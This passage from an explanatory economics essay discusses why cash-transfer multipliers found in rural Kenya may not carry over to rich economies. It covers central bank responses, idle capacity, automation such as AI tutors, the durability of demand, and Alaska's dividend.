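When a dollar moves from owners to workers, sales rise only by the difference between what each group would spend of it, which may be as little as 10 cents. In Kenya, by contrast, recipients spent 93 cents of each dollar, and no local owner lost anything.

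The effect on jobs also depends on how the central bank responds. Kenya's central bank had no reason to react to payments in a few hundred villages, and the Federal Reserve does not set interest rates to suit Alaska alone. But with inflation as high as in 2026, the Fed would probably offset the extra spending from a transfer across the whole United States. The transfer would then change who buys things, and so which products firms make, but would add few jobs in total. In a slump like the one after 2008, the result could be more like Kenya's.

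Rich economies also have less idle capacity, at least in normal times. In Walker and colleagues' survey, 90 percent of rural Kenyan firms and 76 percent of urban ones had no workers besides the owner. In richer countries, customers can travel or order online, so fewer shops sit empty. When Walker and colleagues simulated the cash transfers in a model of the same area, the multiplier was 1.5 rather than 2.5, and it was smaller still in conditions more like a city's.

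Widespread automation could weaken the link between new markets and new jobs. A company that sells an AI tutor can serve another thousand families without hiring anyone, as long as it has enough computing power. If poorer families had more money, they might create a large market for AI tutors but very few jobs for teachers. If they spent the same money on home care or restaurant meals, much more of it would go to wages.

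The estimate of 1.9 jobs per $100,000 comes from an economy where workers receive more than half of what firms produce. If the extra spending went to firms that paid half that share of their output in wages, it would support roughly half as many jobs at the same pay. Automation would therefore weaken the link between customers' spending and employment more than the link between that spending and new products.

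Whether firms develop new products also depends on how long the extra buying power lasts. Drug companies invested after Medicare Part D because they could expect older patients to have insurance for decades, at prices high enough to justify the investment. A one-off gift gives firms no assurance of lasting demand or of such prices. In a formal model, a basic income did not change how much firms automate, but it could still change what they make if it were permanent and large enough for them to plan around.

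Alaska's dividend is permanent, but the state has fewer than 750,000 people, in a country of about 340 million. The extra spending can support another restaurant in Anchorage, which would be a real gain. But carmakers and phone companies design for the whole country or the whole world, so they would make the same models whether or not Alaskans had an extra $2,000 a year. Even a very good study of Alaska's shops would therefore miss any new products that a national dividend might bring.
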